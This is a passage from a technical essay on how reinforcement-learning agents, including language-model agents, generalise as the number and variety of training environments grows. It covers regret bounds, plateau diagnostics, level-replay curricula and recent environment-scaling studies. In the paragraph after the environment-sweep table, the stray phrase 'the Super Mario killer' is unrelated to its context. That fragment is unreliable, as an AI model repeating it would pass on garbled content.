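ignoring logarithms. B is the largest ratio of a task's test probability to its training probability. If a northerly wind makes up 1% of training and 10% of testing, B is at least 10. The multiplier arises because an average over test tasks can be at most B times the average over training tasks. N does not appear in the bound, and S and A do, unlike in the bound for PCE.

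If a test task never occurs in training, B is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. This is true of the same paper's experiments. In Darkroom, a 7 × 7 grid with a hidden goal, the researchers trained on 39 goals and tested on the other 10. Their method still earned 42% more return than the best competing method when the agent collected its own record. Some transfer between neighbouring goals must account for this, and the bound has no term for such transfer.

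The guarantee is also weak because it becomes less likely to hold as the number of test steps grows. Chen and Paternain produce the training labels by trying each action, moving randomly afterwards, and choosing the action with the best result. If each label is wrong with probability 0.001, their bound holds with probability 0.999 to the power of the number of test steps, which is less than 1% for 100 episodes of 49 steps.

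### Regret bounds and measured return curves

The shared-feature bound has the same shape as many measured curves, with large early gains and then a floor. But the curves in the earlier sections mostly show the return of an agent with fixed weights in its first episode on an unseen configuration. This corresponds to K = 1, where the PCE bound allows the agent to lose its whole return. An experimenter could test the theory more directly by letting agents play many episodes in each new configuration and plotting the average loss per episode against N for several values of K.

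The shared-feature bound also gives every task K episodes, whereas most of the experiments on games fix the total. If the total is E episodes, each task gets E/N, and without misspecification the bound on the average regret per episode becomes

constant × H × [ √(d k N / E) + √(d G / E) ]

The regret term for the shared features no longer depends on N, and the term for each task's own weights rises with √N. With a fixed budget, the bound on training regret therefore gets worse with every additional task. Test returns can still improve as N grows, because the bound does not measure how well the training tasks cover the test tasks.

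## Other causes of a plateau, and which configurations to add next

A test curve can flatten because the training set already covers what varies, but also because the agent trains too little on each configuration, the learning algorithm stalls, the network is too small, or the generator keeps producing similar configurations. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a few extra training runs are usually enough to distinguish them.

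### Too little practice on each configuration

Most sweeps fix the total number of training steps, so an agent with more configurations practises less on each. In *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026) trained PPO agents on CartPole for 150,000 steps, using sets of 1 to 61 pole lengths between 0.35 and 0.75 metres. Test scores peaked at about three lengths and were noticeably lower with 31 and 61. An agent with three lengths gets 50,000 steps on each, while one with 61 gets about 2,500, or five full-length episodes.

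The researchers attribute the decline to this dilution, but their design allows another explanation. Twelve of the 16 test lengths lie outside the training range. With three training lengths, two thirds of the episodes start at the ends of the range, closest to those test lengths, compared with about 3% with 61 training lengths.

Increasing the training budget in proportion to N would separate the two explanations. Giving each of the 61 lengths 50,000 steps takes about 3 million steps. The agent trained on three lengths should then also train for 3 million steps, because longer training may change its score too.

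The same test works for any plateau. Suppose test return stops rising at 500 game levels with a budget of 100 million steps. An experimenter can train two agents for 200 million steps each, one on the same 500 levels and the other on 1,000. If both improve equally, the original agent needed more training. If the agent with 1,000 levels does better, the new levels are useful, and the original budget was too small to show their benefit.

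### A learner that stalls

PPO can stop improving even when the agent could still learn more from the same configurations. In each round, it changes the policy to raise a noisy estimate of the return, computed from the latest data. Once the policy is good, the remaining improvements are small compared with the noise, and large changes push the policy back and forth around the optimum. Beukman and colleagues compare this to gradient descent with too large a step size.

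They tested the explanation on their fixed set of 512 robot bodies. When an agent trained with a loose limit on policy changes stopped improving, they reloaded its weights and continued training with a tighter limit. It immediately started learning again and reached the same level as agents trained with the tighter limit from the start. Loosening the limit for a good agent made its success rate fall to the lower plateau. Tuning the network's learning rate could not make up for a loose limit.

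The same restart tests whether the learner caused the plateau. If the training return rises on the same configurations with smaller policy changes or more data per update, the learner was the cause. Another sign is a policy that keeps changing a lot between updates while its return stays flat.

The largest experiment used Kinetix, which generates physics puzzles. With the standard 2,048 parallel simulator copies, the success rate stopped rising after about 5 billion steps and later fell. With about a million copies, on 128 graphics processors, it kept rising up to a trillion steps. For the simplest puzzles, 65,000 copies seemed to be enough. The researchers recommend keeping the learning rate and the size of each minibatch fixed and taking more gradient steps per round, although they also enlarged the minibatches in these runs to save time.

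The greater variety of puzzles cannot be the only reason for the gain, because adding copies also raised the plateau on the 512 fixed bodies. In Kinetix, searching through more candidate puzzles without adding copies did not prevent the stall. But in CartPole, Mráz and Biedenkapp found no consistent difference between one copy and eight.

### A network that is too small

Larger networks generalised better in CoinRun and Procgen. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) used the Procgen game Starpilot and the survival game Craftax to study how large a network should be for a given amount of computation. For each amount, they trained networks of several widths, giving larger networks fewer steps to keep the total number of arithmetic operations the same. They then fitted a curve to the scores to find the best size.

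In both games, the best network size grew roughly as the budget to the power 0.43 or 0.44. With 100 times the budget, the best network is therefore about seven times larger and trains for about 14 times as many steps. At ten times the largest budget used for the fit, the formula's prediction for Craftax was 3% off the best size. A run with 100 times that budget scored 54.0% on the Craftax benchmark, compared with 20.6% for the previous best published result, though it used 135 billion steps instead of 4 billion.

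The formula does not hold at every budget. In Craftax, the larger of two networks did better at 10^14 operations, the smaller at 3 × 10^14, and the larger again at 10^15. The researchers think the agent first learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting once it learned to enter the dungeon, where the first level requires no fighting. Dropping that skill would free capacity in the network, so the smaller one could make use of its extra steps. The success rates for the two skills fit this account. The researchers link the effect to Ray interference, in which one source of reward suppresses learning from another, and conclude that a universal scaling law for reinforcement learning may not exist.

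To test whether the network is too small, one can train a larger one on the same configurations and see whether training and test returns both rise. It is safer to do this at several compute budgets, because a single comparison at 3 × 10^14 operations would have favoured the smaller network.

The choice of score can also hide progress. In Craftax, mean return followed no simple trend as the budget grew, because the size of a reward does not reflect how much the agent has learned. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared agents in pairs on the same 1,024 worlds and converted the win rates into Elo ratings, which rose steadily with the budget. The same comparison could show whether agents are still improving with N when their mean return looks flat.

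### A generator that repeats itself

A generator can produce an enormous number of levels that all lack something the test levels contain. For *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) wrote generators for four arcade games that could each produce between about 10^8 and 10^24 levels. The agents played a new level in every episode. The researchers then tested them on other generated levels and on five human-designed levels per game. The table gives scores as a share of the maximum.

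| Game | Generated levels | Human-made levels |
|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | 63% | 62% |
| Zelda | 64% | 17% |
| Boulderdash | 28% | 14% |
| Frogs | 57% | 0% |

The Frogs agent trained on levels that became harder as it won, because agents that started on the hardest levels learned nothing. The Solarfox figures come from a single training run. In Zelda, training for 100 million steps instead of 60 million raised the average score on generated levels from 3.6 to 4.4, but the average on human-made levels fell from 1.5 to 1.4.

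To find out what the generators left out, the researchers used principal component analysis to reduce each level to two numbers, then plotted 1,000 generated levels per game together with the human-made ones. In Boulderdash, all five human-made levels lay far from the generated ones, which looked more like caves. One human-made Frogs level has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces. The other four human-made Frogs levels lay near a small cluster of generated levels, yet the agent failed on them too, so closeness in such a plot does not guarantee transfer.

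A more direct test compares the agent's return on new levels from the training generator with its return on levels from another source, preferably the one it will face in use. If the return on the other source is much lower, more levels from the same generator are unlikely to help. Replacing some training levels with levels from the new source, at the same N and budget, shows whether variety was the problem.

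### Replaying the most useful levels

Training need not give every level equal time. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, introduced a method (PLR) that keeps a score for each level the agent has played. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Before each episode, choose at random between a new level and a replay. With a finite training set, the chance of a replay equals the share of levels already played.
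2. For a replay, pick a level with a high score or one that the agent has not played for a long time.
3. After the episode, update the level's score to the average size of the critic's errors in predicting the return.

The probability of replaying a level is

(1 − ρ) × its share by score + ρ × its share by time since last played

A level's score-based probability depends only on its rank and is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β). With the best settings for Procgen, β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the top-ranked level gets about 99.9% of this probability. The agent therefore repeats one level until its score drops, while the other term keeps old scores up to date.

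Prediction errors are small on levels the agent has mastered and on levels where it always fails, because the critic predicts both outcomes correctly. They are largest on levels the agent solves only some of the time, so training moves towards harder levels as the agent improves.

With 200 training levels per game, test return in Procgen was on average 28% higher with Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) than with uniform sampling. The gain varied by game. In BigFish, the score rose from 3.7 to 10.9, which accounts for about 12 of the 28 percentage points. In Heist, where agents trained on 200 levels play no better than chance, it rose only from 2.8 to 2.9. In a difficult MiniGrid task, PLR with 6,000 levels beat uniform sampling from about 4 billion.

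### Designing levels for the agent

PLR chooses among levels that a generator happens to produce. In unsupervised environment design, a teacher chooses the environment's free parameters, such as the positions of walls, to suit the agent's current ability. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that random parameters rarely produce structured mazes, while a teacher that minimises the agent's return can simply make the goal unreachable. Their algorithm, PAIRED, uses regret instead, and trains a second agent, the antagonist, to estimate it:

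1. The teacher generates a level.
2. The agent and the antagonist each play it several times.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the agent's average return.
4. Training changes the teacher and the antagonist to increase this number, and the agent to reduce it.

If the goal is unreachable, both agents earn nothing and the regret is zero. If the antagonist earns 0.8 and the agent averages 0.3, the regret is 0.5, which rewards the teacher for a level that is hard but solvable. The antagonist stands in for the instance-optimal policy, so the regret estimate is accurate only if the antagonist is close to optimal on that level.

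Later methods replaced the learned teacher with replay. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) introduced a robust version of PLR that updates the policy only on replayed levels and uses new levels only for scoring. In mazes, both versions of PLR beat PAIRED with less than a tenth as many training steps. Robust PLR also beat training on random levels after the same number of policy updates, but that comparison excludes the extra steps it uses for scoring. ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), makes small edits to replayed levels, so that simple levels gradually become complex. Its agents solved a large test maze in 53% of attempts, compared with 25% for PLR.

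Much of the later criticism concerns how these methods estimate regret. Calculating exact regret requires the optimal policy for every level, so they use substitutes such as prediction errors. *No Regrets* (2024) tested several methods in JaxNav, a simulated navigation task, and found that their average success rates were similar. A simpler score, p × (1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level, improved results on the hardest levels. It is highest at p = 0.5 and zero for levels that the agent always or never solves. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026) also objects that current methods assume unlimited interaction between teacher and agent.

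*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) is the broadest test so far. It compares 14 ways of choosing terrain for five simulated four-legged robots, with equal numbers of training steps and five runs per method and robot. The table gives success rates for two of the robots, on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty and on structured terrain, such as stairs and trenches, that no method had trained on.

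| Training terrain | Go1, random | Go1, structured | Barkour, random | Barkour, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full difficulty | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Random, easy only | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Random, mixed difficulty | 61.2% | 42.5% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| Harder after success | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| Robust PLR | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
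| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |

Robust PLR beat training on full-difficulty random terrain on both robots, but training on easier terrain helped more on the random tests. Testing at low difficulty could explain part of this advantage, but not all of it, because training on full-difficulty terrain was not among the best methods even on full-difficulty tests. On structured terrain, easy training alone did worse than a simple rule from robotics practice that makes the terrain harder when at least half of the robots succeed and easier when they barely move.

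No method was best on every robot. The success rates on these two robots were still rising when training ended after a billion steps, so a larger budget could change the ranking. The rule that makes terrain harder after success kept the same 256 terrains for the whole run and changed only their difficulty, while the other methods could draw new terrain throughout. The ranking could therefore change if every method had to use the same small, fixed set of configurations.

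### Changing the configuration within an episode

Mráz and Biedenkapp vary the configuration within each training episode but keep it constant during tests. One of their schedules makes the pole length c swing around its starting value c₀:

c at step t = c₀ + A × sin(ωt)

A sets the size of the swing and ω sets its speed. Other schedules drift steadily or jump at random times. The researchers also varied the position of a load on a two-legged walker and on a racing car. The table compares the best schedule with training on constant configurations, with results averaged over tests inside and outside the training range.

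| Task | Agent observes the configuration | Constant | Best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Yes | 429 | 468 |
| CartPole | No | 410 | 463 |
| Walker | Yes | 31 | 151 |
| Walker | No | 92 | 131 |
| Car, load moved sideways | Yes | −86 | −35 |
| Car, load moved sideways | No | 104 | 592 |

The researchers picked the best schedules by their test scores, which exaggerates the gains. When the load moved along the length of the car and the agent could not observe it, only three of nine types of schedule beat constant training.

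Changing the configuration did not lead the agent to visit more states. The researchers divided CartPole's four-variable state space into 20,736 cells, and the agent visited between 6.5% and 6.9% of them under every training method, with no significant differences. They conclude that the benefit comes from the order in which the agent experiences different dynamics. However, the cells do not include pole length. An agent that visited the same states under more pole lengths would get the same count, so the schedules may still have widened the agent's coverage of configurations.

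This would also explain why the number of starting lengths hardly mattered when the pole's length changed. Even an agent with one starting length then trains on many lengths. Where a simulator allows such changes, they can add variety without new configurations or extra steps.

### Deciding what to buy

The tests above can be combined into a short procedure. Each comparison needs several training runs per setting and a separate set of configurations for the final score.

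1. **Check the training return.** Compare it with a strong reference, such as an agent that knows the configuration. If it falls well short, restart from the saved weights with smaller policy changes or more data per update, then try a larger network. If the agent has to identify a hidden configuration, give it memory. More configurations will not fix these problems.
2. **Check the variety.** Test the agent on new configurations from the training generator and on some from the intended use. If it does much worse on those from the intended use, buy more varied configurations, or change the generator to include what it leaves out.
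3. **Compare experience with quantity.** Train one agent on the same N configurations for twice as many steps, and another on 2N configurations for the same doubled number of steps. If both improve equally, buy more experience. If the agent with 2N does better, buy more configurations.
4. **Try a different selection.** If neither agent improves, change how training uses the existing configurations, for example with easier starting levels, prioritised replay or changes within an episode. If that does not help either, further spending on configurations of the same kind is unlikely to pay off.

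## Language-model agents: how many environments before gains shrink

Large language models can also act as agents by writing commands that run code, search a website or book a flight in an app. Researchers train these agents with reinforcement learning on a collection of environments and must decide how many to include. An environment, as papers on these agents call a configuration, can be a code repository, a website, an app or a tool server (a program that gives the agent a set of tools). Each has its own stored data, error messages and rules for what a command does.

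A task is a single request inside one environment. In a shopping app, returning a shirt and cancelling an order are two tasks, because the app works the same way for both. They are like two goals in the same maze. A second shop with different tools and a different returns procedure is a new environment, and so a new configuration, like a new maze.

### Environments, tasks and repeated attempts

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures separately how much an agent gains from more environments, more tasks and more attempts at each task. The experiments used Qwen3 language models, whose weights are public, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The main training method was GRPO, in which the model attempts each task several times (here eight) and training reinforces the attempts that score better than the others.

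In the main experiments, the model solves maths problems using a Python server whose behaviour varies. Some servers keep variables between calls, and others start afresh each time. Some block a common numerical library or cut off the output after 200 characters. Each maths problem counts as a task, and each server that behaves differently counts as a separate environment.

The researchers varied one quantity over a 32-fold range while fixing the other two, with three training runs per setting. The table gives the results for the model with 8 billion weights. The exponent α measures how fast the loss falls as the quantity grows.

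| Quantity | Range tested | Value when fixed | α | Increase needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 8 to 256 | 256 | 0.41 | 5.4 times |
| Tasks | 320 to 10,240 | 10,240 | 0.26 | 14 times |
| Attempts per task and environment | 1 to 32 | 8 | 0.11 | 550 times |

Every run in the environment sweep contained about two million attempts, so an agent with 8 environments visited each one 32,000 times, and an agent with 256 visited each one 1,000 times. The exponent for environments already includes the effect of having less practice in each environment, which may have hurt the Super Mario killer. The sweep over attempts had the opposite bias, because 32 attempts produce 32 times as much training text as one. With the amount of text equalised, the exponent for attempts fell to 0.08.

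The order of the three exponents was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training algorithm and type of software that He and colleagues tried. These included two other model families, the PPO algorithm, and agents that work on code, websites and apps.

### What the fitted law implies

The researchers convert the success rate p into a loss, L = −log p. A success rate of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, 50% gives 0.69, and 100% gives 0. For each quantity D they then fit

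L = K × D^(−α) + L∞

L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited D, and K × D^(−α) is the reducible loss, which more data can remove. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much data, which gives the last column of the table above. The next table applies the law to environments, with the reducible loss at 8 environments set to 100.

| Step | Reducible loss afterwards | Removed by this step | Removed per added environment |
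|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 75.3 | 24.7 | 3.09 |
| 16 to 32 | 56.6 | 18.6 | 1.16 |
| 32 to 64 | 42.6 | 14.0 | 0.44 |
| 64 to 128 | 32.1 | 10.5 | 0.16 |
| 128 to 256 | 24.2 | 7.9 | 0.06 |

Each doubling of the number of environments removes a quarter of the remaining reducible loss, but an environment added in the last doubling reduces the loss only about a fiftieth as much as one added in the first.

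Under this law, gains shrink from the start but never stop. The curve has the same shape at every scale, so a plot up to 100 environments has a bend, and a plot up to 1,000 has the same bend ten times further along. If a power law holds, the saturation point therefore depends only on how small a gain one is willing to ignore. The warehouse curve differs because the share of unseen layouts falls exponentially, and the number of possible layouts determines where the curve flattens.

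The distance argument for d varying factors also gave a power law, N^(−1/d). An exponent of 0.41 would correspond to between two and three factors, but these experiments don't show that distance to the nearest environment is the cause.

The effects of the three quantities also depend on each other. With few environments, adding tasks brought almost no improvement. This is partly because a given drop in L multiplies the success rate by a fixed factor, which adds few percentage points when the rate is low. He et al. explain the effect by arguing that task variety matters only once there are enough environments. A developer who writes thousands of new tasks for a handful of apps should therefore expect gains to level off early.

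### New worlds, new structure and new content

Counting environments ignores how much they differ. He et al. distinguish three levels of difference. A new world is another repository, app or website with its own data. New structure changes how the agent interacts with the same world, for example through different tools or a different format for test results. New content changes only the starting data or the random seed.

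| What is new | α | Increase needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| World | 0.44 | 4.8 times |
| Structure | 0.28 | 12 times |
| Content only | 0.07 | about 20,000 times |

The figures for worlds and structure come from a joint fit to the experiments on code, apps and websites. The maths experiments use only one world, Python, so their exponent of 0.41 measures structure alone. The researchers think structure matters more there because there is no variety of worlds to provide the same benefit.

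To compare worlds against structure directly, they kept the number of environments at 64 and changed the split between worlds and variants per world. The table gives success rates. The code tests used repositories absent from training, and the app tests required at least one unseen app.

| Worlds × variants of each | Code | Apps | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 | 18.0% | 28.1% | 24.0% |
| 2 × 32 | 22.4% | 32.8% | 28.5% |
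| 4 × 16 | 25.2% | 35.6% | 31.3% |
| 8 × 8 | 26.1% | 36.5% | Not tested |

The first doubling of the number of worlds added 4.4 points on code, and the third added 0.9. Some of the slowdown comes from the experimental design, which halves the number of variants per world each time the number of worlds doubles. At 4 worlds with 16 variants each, doubling the number of worlds helped as much as tripling the number of variants per world.

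For a coding agent, much of the structure lies in the harness, the software that builds the code, runs the tests and lets the agent edit files. Changing the harness around a familiar repository therefore counts as new structure. With the harness fixed and the number of repositories varied from 1 to 11, the exponent was 0.46, close to the figure for worlds in the joint fit. A coding agent thus seems to learn more from a new repository than from a new harness around a familiar one, though 11 repositories is a small sample for estimating an exponent.

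It seems to matter less which part of the structure changes. In the maths experiments, the exponent was 0.42 when every pair of servers had different tools, and 0.39 when the pool also included servers that differed only in their data format or in how the same tools behaved. This difference is within the margin of error. By contrast, using 256 copies of the same server with different random seeds gave almost no benefit.

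Generators often produce environments that repeat an existing structure. He and colleagues had to generate 2,048 Python servers to get 256 with distinct structures. A developer who counted all 2,048 would overstate the size of the training set eightfold and underestimate the gain from each distinct environment.

### Running out of distinct structures

The supply of structures is also limited. For code, apps and websites, the generator combines four kinds of setting with 4, 4, 3 and 8 options, so it can produce at most 384 distinct structures. After that, more computing time yields only duplicates, and getting new structures requires designing new options or finding new worlds.

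Agents trained on 16 environments, enough to include every option at least once, reached 27.8%. Those trained on 48, enough to include every pair of options, reached 31.6%, and those trained on the full pool of 256 reached 34.5%. The agents evidently benefited from seeing options in larger combinations. If they had learned each option separately, as the explanation of the 25-layout plateau in Four-Rooms assumes, the curve should have flattened at about 16 environments.

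### A calibration run that flattens early

One of the paper's results does not fit the power law. Before the main sweeps, He and colleagues ran a calibration to choose a fixed value for each quantity. With 64, 128, 256 and 512 environments, the model with 8 billion weights solved 28.1%, 30.4%, 31.2% and 31.5% of test problems. The success rate seems to level off at about 128 environments.

In the main sweep, by contrast, the loss kept falling between 64 and 256 environments, with an exponent of 0.37 or 0.38. At that rate, 28.1% at 64 environments would rise to about 47% at 256, but the calibration found 31.2%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. Different fixed values for tasks and attempts probably did not cause it, because the exponent stayed between 0.36 and 0.42 when the researchers varied those values from a quarter to double their original size.

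The calibration also casts some doubt on the order of the exponents, because an eightfold increase in environments added 3.4 points and an eightfold increase in tasks added 3.3. The comparison between worlds and structure is firmer evidence because it uses measured success rates rather than a fitted curve. For the 8-billion-weight model, the law is a poor basis for predicting how much a particular number of extra environments will add.

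He and colleagues claim only the ranking of the exponents and warn that the values may change for larger models. The environment sweeps cover models of up to 14 billion weights. The success rate also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. An agent that gives up on cancelling an order scores zero, and so does one that cancels somebody else's order.

### What another environment costs

Environments may not be the best purchase even if they have the steepest curve. In these experiments, generating an environment cost $4.10 and a task $0.18, so one environment cost about as much as 23 tasks. On code, apps and websites, the exponents for structure (0.28) and tasks (0.24 to 0.27) are too close to tell apart. He and colleagues therefore recommend buying tasks once the pool covers the main structures. They prioritise new worlds until the full cost of one exceeds roughly $40, and think a repository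 with working tests probably costs more than that.

Generated environments also contribute less than real ones. The researchers estimate that one from the best generation method contributes about 71% as much as a real one when half the set is generated. Success peaked at about 2.4 generated environments per real one. At 9.4 per real one, it was 5% lower than with real environments alone. If success rises and then falls as a developer adds generated environments, the cause may therefore be their quality rather than the number of configurations.

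To test the recommendations, the researchers used results from smaller models and budgets to choose a mix of 500 environments, 9,800 tasks and 30 attempts for the model with 14 billion weights. The model solved 51.3% of test problems, against a prediction of 51.7%. When almost all of the same budget went on repeated attempts, it solved 42.9%. The generator could not supply 500 distinct structures, so 116 of the environments reused an existing structure in a different world.

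### Four hundred puzzle generators

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) tested transfer to kinds of environment absent from training. They wrote 400 programs by hand, each of which generates one type of problem, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and checks the answer. The model has to work out the answer in text without running code. They reserved 50 programs for testing and trained four models, one each on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the others. Each larger set included all the smaller ones, so a lucky choice of programs cannot explain the differences between the models.

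Accuracy on the 50 unseen problem types rose with every increase in the training set for all four models. More data alone cannot explain this, since a single program can generate unlimited problems. However, the last step multiplies the number of programs by 16, so the four points cannot show whether accuracy levelled off at, say, 40 programs or was still rising at 256.

How this result relates to the exponents above depends on what counts as an environment. He and colleagues list RLVE among the methods that generate tasks, because its programs pose problems rather than offer tools with their own behaviour. Zeng and colleagues count each program as an environment because it has its own rules and checker. A gain from 256 programs therefore cannot simply be treated as a gain from 256 tool servers.

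The study also postponed one kind of plateau by adjusting difficulty during training. As with game levels, a model learns little from problems that it always or never solves. RLVE starts each program at its lowest difficulty and raises the top level by one whenever the model solves at least 90% of problems at that level. After 400 training steps, the levels reached ranged from 0 to 12 across 256 programs, so no single setting would have suited all of them. Every model did worse when trained on a fixed difficulty range of 0 to 20.

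In a further experiment, Zeng and colleagues started from a model with 1.5 billion weights that had stopped improving on a fixed set of about 136,000 problems. Training on all 400 programs raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points in about 1,100 hours of GPU time, while continuing on the old problems added 0.49 points in 3,600 hours. The model had little left to learn from the old problems but could still improve. The new training changed both the variety of problems and the way their difficulty adapted, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

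### Whether gains shrink between 50 and 85 tool servers

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, used language models to write and test 85 tool servers with 842 tools, for areas such as shopping, finance and travel. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights, first by imitating recorded conversations and then by reinforcement learning. They repeated the training with random subsets of 50 and 75 servers and tested all the models on multi-turn conversations in BFCL, a tool-use benchmark.

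Scores rose with each increase in the number of servers. The gain from 50 to 75 servers was larger than the gain from 75 to 85, which the researchers describe as diminishing returns. But the first step adds 25 servers and the second only 10, so returns per server diminish only if the first gain is more than 2.5 times the second.

The paper plots the scores for 50 and 75 servers but doesn't give their values, so only the average gain over all 85 can be computed exactly.

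| Model | Untrained score | Score with 85 servers | Gain per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion weights | 16.75 | 28.38 | 0.14 points |
| 4 billion weights | 33.50 | 48.50 | 0.18 points |
| 8 billion weights | 41.25 | 49.00 | 0.09 points |

These averages cannot show a trend, and they count everything the model learned from training, including how to format a tool call, as an effect of the servers.

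Even exact scores might not show whether the gain per server shrinks. A power law with an exponent of 0.41 predicts that the first step reduces the loss 3.6 times as much as the second. Suppose the two steps together added 5 points. The gains would be 3.6 and 1.4 points if every server contributed equally, and 3.9 and 1.1 points if they were in the proportions of the power law. Normal variation between training runs could hide that difference of about 0.3 points in each step. Training on subsets of 10, 20, 40 and 80 servers would give a much clearer answer, provided that the number of training conversations stayed the same.

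### Why counts from different projects do not compare

Other projects have built larger collections, but a collection's size is a poor guide to its results. *Agent World Model* describes a pipeline that generated 1,000 environments, and *EnvScaler* (2026) one that generated 191. Xu, Wang and colleagues compared published models from both projects with their own. The table shows results for the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 on the multi-turn conversations, and average scores over four benchmarks for two model sizes.

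| Training data | Environments | Tasks | Several turns, 4 billion | Average, 4 billion | Average, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 33.5 | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| *Agent World Model* | 526 | 3,315 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 28.7 |
| *EnvScaler* | 191 | 11,572 | 45.0 | 29.6 | 32.7 |
| *EnvFactory* | 85 | 2,575 | 48.5 | 30.8 | 33.4 |

The models rank in reverse order of the number of environments they trained on, but this doesn't show that fewer environments are better, because the training methods also differed. The model trained on 526 environments used reinforcement learning alone, while the other two also imitated recorded conversations. When Xu, Wang and colleagues left out the imitation stage, their model with 4 billion weights scored 41.4 on multi-turn conversations, close to the 40.8 of the model trained on 526 environments. Most of the 7.7-point lead on that test therefore came from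 imitation. Training on 85 servers still matched training on a collection six times as large, which suggests that the larger collection contains many similar environments, that its environments resemble the benchmark less, or that the benchmark tests skills a model can already learn from a few dozen servers.
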